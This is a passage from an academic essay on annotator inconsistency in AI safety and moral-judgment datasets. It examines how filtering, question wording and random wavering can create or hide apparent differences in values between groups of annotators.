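But requests on the same theme should not all get the same rating. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 to cover the whole range. Suppose one annotator rates every request about self-harm at 90 and every request about money at 30, whatever the details, which gives her a ratio of zero. Another reads the details and spreads her ratings evenly between 10 and 90 on both topics, so her ratio is about one, the same as for someone who clicks at random. Both of these annotators might repeat every rating a week later.

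If the two topics have the same number of requests, the first annotator's average is 60 and the second's is 50. People who treat a whole topic as dangerous tend to look strict and consistent on this measure, which could explain part of the correlation. Filtering might then remove some of the people who read the requests most carefully.

It would also remove a point of view, because the filter tends to exclude more permissive people. The measure has a correlation of −0.65 with annotators' average ratings, or about 42% shared variance, so selecting on it partly selects for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude a particular social group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a related argument about voting on whether posts are hateful or merely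 offensive, and filtering could silence a minority before the vote takes place.

Ghafouri and colleagues can reply that treating all annotators alike gives careless answers as much influence as considered ones, and that mistakes about harm can have serious consequences. The existing ratings provide a partial test of whether inconsistent annotators are careless. People who click at random will average about 50, so carelessness should lower the ratings of very harmful requests and raise those of harmless ones, while leniency should lower ratings across most of the range. If inconsistent annotators rate even the mildest requests lower than everyone else does, careless clicking is a poor explanation. A developer who wants a stricter system can lower the threshold from 50, which is more honest than changing whose opinions count.

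Repeated questions would give a better filter, but not a neutral one. Suppose one annotator rates a request at 55 one day and 45 the next, while another rates it at 95 and then 65. Only the first has reversed her yes-or-no verdict, although her rating moved much less. A filter based on these verdicts would remove people with moderate views and make the remaining annotators look more divided than the public is.

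Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information and suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight instead. This reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. If the consistent half received 80% of the weight, the average harm rating would still rise by about 4 points.

They also say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. A model trained on filtered answers will probably do well on test answers that went through the same filter and badly on test answers that include everyone's wavering, so neither test is fair. A better test would ask all the annotators again with new wording, including those the filter removed, and check whether the filtered model predicts the verdicts each of them repeats.

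## When a difference between groups of annotators is a difference in values

Many datasets record annotators' age, gender, country or politics, and researchers use these details to report that one group judges something more harshly than another. Wording or random wavering can produce such a gap even when the groups hold the same mix of settled views. Wavering can also hide a real difference between groups.

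### A false gap and a hidden one

Suppose two groups, X and Y, judge Dana's lie. The steady annotators in each group split evenly between yes and no. The wording-led annotators, who say yes to wording A and no to wording B, make up 20% of X and 60% of Y.

| Wording used | X says yes | Y says yes | Gap (Y minus X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| B for everyone | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
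| A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A for X, B for Y | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| B for X, A for Y | 40% | 80% | +40 points |

A researcher who used wording A with 200 people from each group would find a 20-point gap, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and would probably report that Y is more tolerant of kind lies. A colleague who used wording B would report the opposite with equal confidence. The groups have the same steady views, but wording sways one group more easily than the other.

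Using the same wording for both groups therefore doesn't prevent a false gap. If the groups had equal shares of wording-led annotators, all leaning the same way, either wording would shift both groups' answers equally and create no gap. The researcher needs to know how unstable the answers are in each group, which an average over all annotators won't show.

Random wavering more often hides a difference between groups. Suppose that 80% of the steady members of X say yes, compared with 20% of the steady members of Y, and that half of each group answers at random. Then 65% of X and 35% of Y say yes, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30.

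Random wavering can also create a gap between groups if one group wavers more. For example, 80% of the steady people in each of two groups, X and Y, might say yes. If everyone in X is steady but half of Y answers yes or no at random, then 80% of X and 65% of Y will say yes.

### Correcting for random wavering

Psychologists have a standard way to undo this kind of shrinkage, called the correction for attenuation:

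corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Reliability is the between-person variance divided by the total variance. In the example with the hidden gap, if the groups are the same size, the correlation between group and answer is 0.30. Half of the variance is within-person, so reliability is 0.5 and the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.5, or 0.42.

This is still less than the 60-point gap between steady members, because the formula covers everybody, including the people with no settled answer. Recovering the 60 points requires a further assumption, that all the wavering comes from people who answer as if tossing a coin. If p is the share of a group who say yes and r is how often its members contradict themselves when asked again, then:

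share of steady members who say yes = (p − r) / (1 − 2r)

Here r is 25% in both groups, so the formula gives 80% for X and 20% for Y. Because the formula treats each group separately, it also removes the false gap between 80% and 65% that appears when r is zero in X and 25% in Y.

The same two answers per person are equally consistent with another explanation of the hidden gap between the groups. Perhaps everyone has a usual answer and departs from it about 15% of the time, in which case the gap in usual answers is 42 points. Collecting ten answers per person would distinguish the two explanations. About half of the people would give the same answer all ten times if the wavering came only from those who answer at random, compared with about a fifth if everyone wavered equally.

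Both accounts assume that wavering is equally likely to produce a yes or a no, and that people don't repeat an answer just because they remember it. Neither correction removes a gap caused by the wording. If everybody reads wording A both times, the wording-led annotators never contradict themselves, so r is zero and the false 20-point gap remains. If some people also answer at random, correcting for them makes the false gap larger.

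### How frames and groups become entangled

The 40-point gaps in the table arise when each group reads a different wording, as can easily happen with translation. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan image labellers who seemed to make errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English counterparts. If everyone in X reads English and everyone in Y reads Spanish, no analysis of their answers can separate the effect of language from the effect of group. A team would need bilingual annotators who answer in both languages, or several translations assigned at random.

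Using only one language causes a different problem. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments of English comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries, but accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well, and they may not be typical of their countries. Participants said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, but only about 2% of the time in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Weak English probably doesn't explain this, since the rates were high in North America and Oceania. People in some regions may be less willing to admit confusion, in which case their ratings contain more guesses.

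Recruitment can have a similar effect. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the general population. If a team adds older people through a survey company, the new recruits may differ from the younger workers in pay, screen layout and annotation experience as well as age.

Groups may also see different items, or the same items in a different order. A mild insult may seem harmless after ten vicious ones, and Xu and Jurgens note that order and fatigue can shift people's answers. If a team recruits one group late and gives it the leftover batches, the effect of order could be mistaken for a difference in tolerance. Shuffling the items separately for each person avoids this.

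Even under identical conditions, groups may understand a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for items that work differently across groups. The test would flag the item about Dana's lie if members of X and Y who judged most other items alike still judged this one differently. But they might do so because they understand "acceptable" differently or because they disagree about lying, so the researcher also has to interview some of them.

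### What studies of annotator diversity measured

The best-known studies of differences between groups of annotators recruited many people and recorded who they were, but they do not report how often annotators gave the same answer when asked again.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences between groups can't come from their having judged different conversations. They excluded 19 people for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. These checks catch carelessness but not wavering by people who take their time. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from noise.

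The overall label may also exaggerate small differences in care. Annotators answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". An annotator who clicks "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions, independently each time, will call a safe conversation unsafe 15% of the time. With a 2% error rate, this rises to 28%. Two groups that differed only in this way would show a 13-point gap in apparent strictness.

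In D3CODE, each participant rated 40 comments for offensiveness, including five harmless ones that served as an attention check. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders, though only three of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Random wavering alone wouldn't make people agree more with others from their own region than with outsiders.

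The 0.14 is hard to interpret without the missing baseline. If participants who rated the same comments twice agreed with themselves at 0.20, people in the same region would agree with each other almost as much as they agree with their own earlier ratings. If participants agreed with themselves at 0.90, each region would contain a wide range of settled views.

Davani and colleagues also compared the regions' majority verdicts on each comment. For comments that mention social groups, the standard deviation of these verdicts averaged 0.47. The paper's examples suggest that the verdicts were yes or no. If so, tossing a coin for each of the eight regions would give an average of 0.46 to 0.50, depending on the formula. The regions could therefore have produced this figure even if they all had the same evenly divided mix of views.

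Half of the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. Comparing the regional gaps between these two groups would test whether the gaps come partly from different readings of "offensive", but the paper's regional analyses combine the two groups.

#### Groups and the individuals in them

Even when two groups' averages really differ, we can infer little from that about any particular member. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) examined whether knowing annotators' groups helps to predict their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and a model with a separate output for each person. They added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with those from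 layers for randomly shuffled groups.

The real gender groups did no better than shuffled ones. The average F1 score for women was 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones, and for men it was 67.7 and 67.6. The groups may still differ in their average views, because the model could already learn each person's habits from their own labels. We also can't tell how much of the remaining error was wavering, since the study has no self-agreement baseline.

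Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings, using five datasets with a combined 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. For annotators in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions slightly, and adding their ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, neither improved on the text alone. The small improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique, and so identified them as an ID number would.

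This is good evidence that these four traits predict individual judgments poorly. It is weaker evidence of individual values, because an ID number, like an annotator embedding, can also reflect how a person uses the scale or which frame she saw.

Some differences between groups may look more certain than they are because researchers treat repeated labels from one person as if they came from different people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (*Who and What?*, 2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, in which 262 people gave about 50 offensiveness ratings each. An earlier analysis had found differences by age, gender, race and education. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for how strict each annotator was in general, no overall difference between groups remained. They found the same in a dataset of hate speech ratings.

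If lasting differences in strictness between annotators made up 20% of the variance in ratings, 50 ratings from one person would estimate a group's average only about as precisely as five ratings from different people. An analysis that treats all 50 as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in a gap between groups that depends on which individuals happened to join.

Maurer and colleagues used a method that pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed modest gaps. They did find that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. This finding is more informative than an overall gap between the age groups, because a general habit of giving high ratings wouldn't produce it. But each person rated each comment only once, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have given the same rating again.

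Most of these datasets concern offensive or unsafe language, and the others cover politeness, intimacy and sentiment. There is less evidence on moral verdicts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses data from the same Reddit forum as *Scruples*. It cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

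### Do some groups waver more than others?

False gaps are less likely if all groups are equally unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether groups differ in stability by trying to predict how inconsistent 97 PluriHarms annotators were from their race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, online habits and psychological traits. These variables explained little or nothing. The clearest result was that women were slightly more inconsistent, but this fell short of the usual standard for significance. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't use such traits to identify inconsistent annotators in advance.

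This counts against the idea that one demographic group is responsible for most of the inconsistency, but it doesn't rule out moderate differences. The estimate for Black annotators ranged from about −0.05 to 0.11 on the inconsistency scale. The upper end is larger than the typical spread between annotators after accounting for the traits, which was about 0.09.

The result also depends on their scale, which measures how widely a person's ratings vary among different requests on the same theme and includes no repeated or reworded questions. Groups X and Y could have the same score even if people in Y were three times as likely to change their answers with the wording. The groups could also be equally unstable on average but differ by topic, with one perhaps wavering about lying and the other about debts. Instability does seem to depend heavily on the topic, since harm themes accounted for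 about half of the variance in the model and annotators for only about a tenth.

The four annotators of VARIERR NLI, by contrast, differed widely in how often they rejected their own labels. Neither result shows whether one social group's answers depend more on wording than another's. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same reworded questions.

### What a claim about group values needs

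Before claiming that X and Y have different values, researchers should compare how often members of each group contradict themselves, how often two members of the same group disagree, and how often a member of X disagrees with a member of Y. In the example with the hidden gap, these rates are 25%, 46% and 55%. If the last two rates were equal, there would be no sign of a difference between the groups.

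Both groups also need to see the same set of frames, assigned at random. The gap between the groups can change somewhat in size when the frame changes, but it should keep its direction and also appear among people who answer consistently. If 100 members of each group had judged Dana's lie under both wordings in the first example, about 20 in X and 60 in Y would have switched, and the rest would have split evenly in both groups. The researcher would then report that Y is more sensitive to the wording, not that it is more tolerant of lies.

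A gap between groups that disappears under a new wording may still be real, because the new wording may have left out a fact that matters to one group. Members of both groups should check that the versions are equivalent.

Perspectivists can reply that such demands would delay the inclusion of people whom datasets already neglect. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly, and that collecting more data from minoritised groups can overburden those groups. Small groups may never meet a strict statistical standard. The toxicity data from 5,002 people included only 23 who identified as non-binary, and with 23 answers the margin of error on an even split is about 20 percentage points. It would also be unfair to require this evidence only for newly included people when nobody required it for the answers already in the dataset.

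This is a strong objection to making recruitment depend on a proven difference. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. But publishing a difference that doesn't exist can also harm the group, for instance if a developer then builds a chatbot that assumes its members don't mind being lied to.

Some of the checks also take little extra work. Assigning wordings at random requires no extra labels. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that writing 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings takes two to four hours of skilled work, but that is less than 15 seconds per pair, which seems far too optimistic for moral questions. A team could start with a few dozen pairs and spread a small number of paid repeats across all groups. Meanwhile, it can release the new group's labels and describe any gap as provisional.
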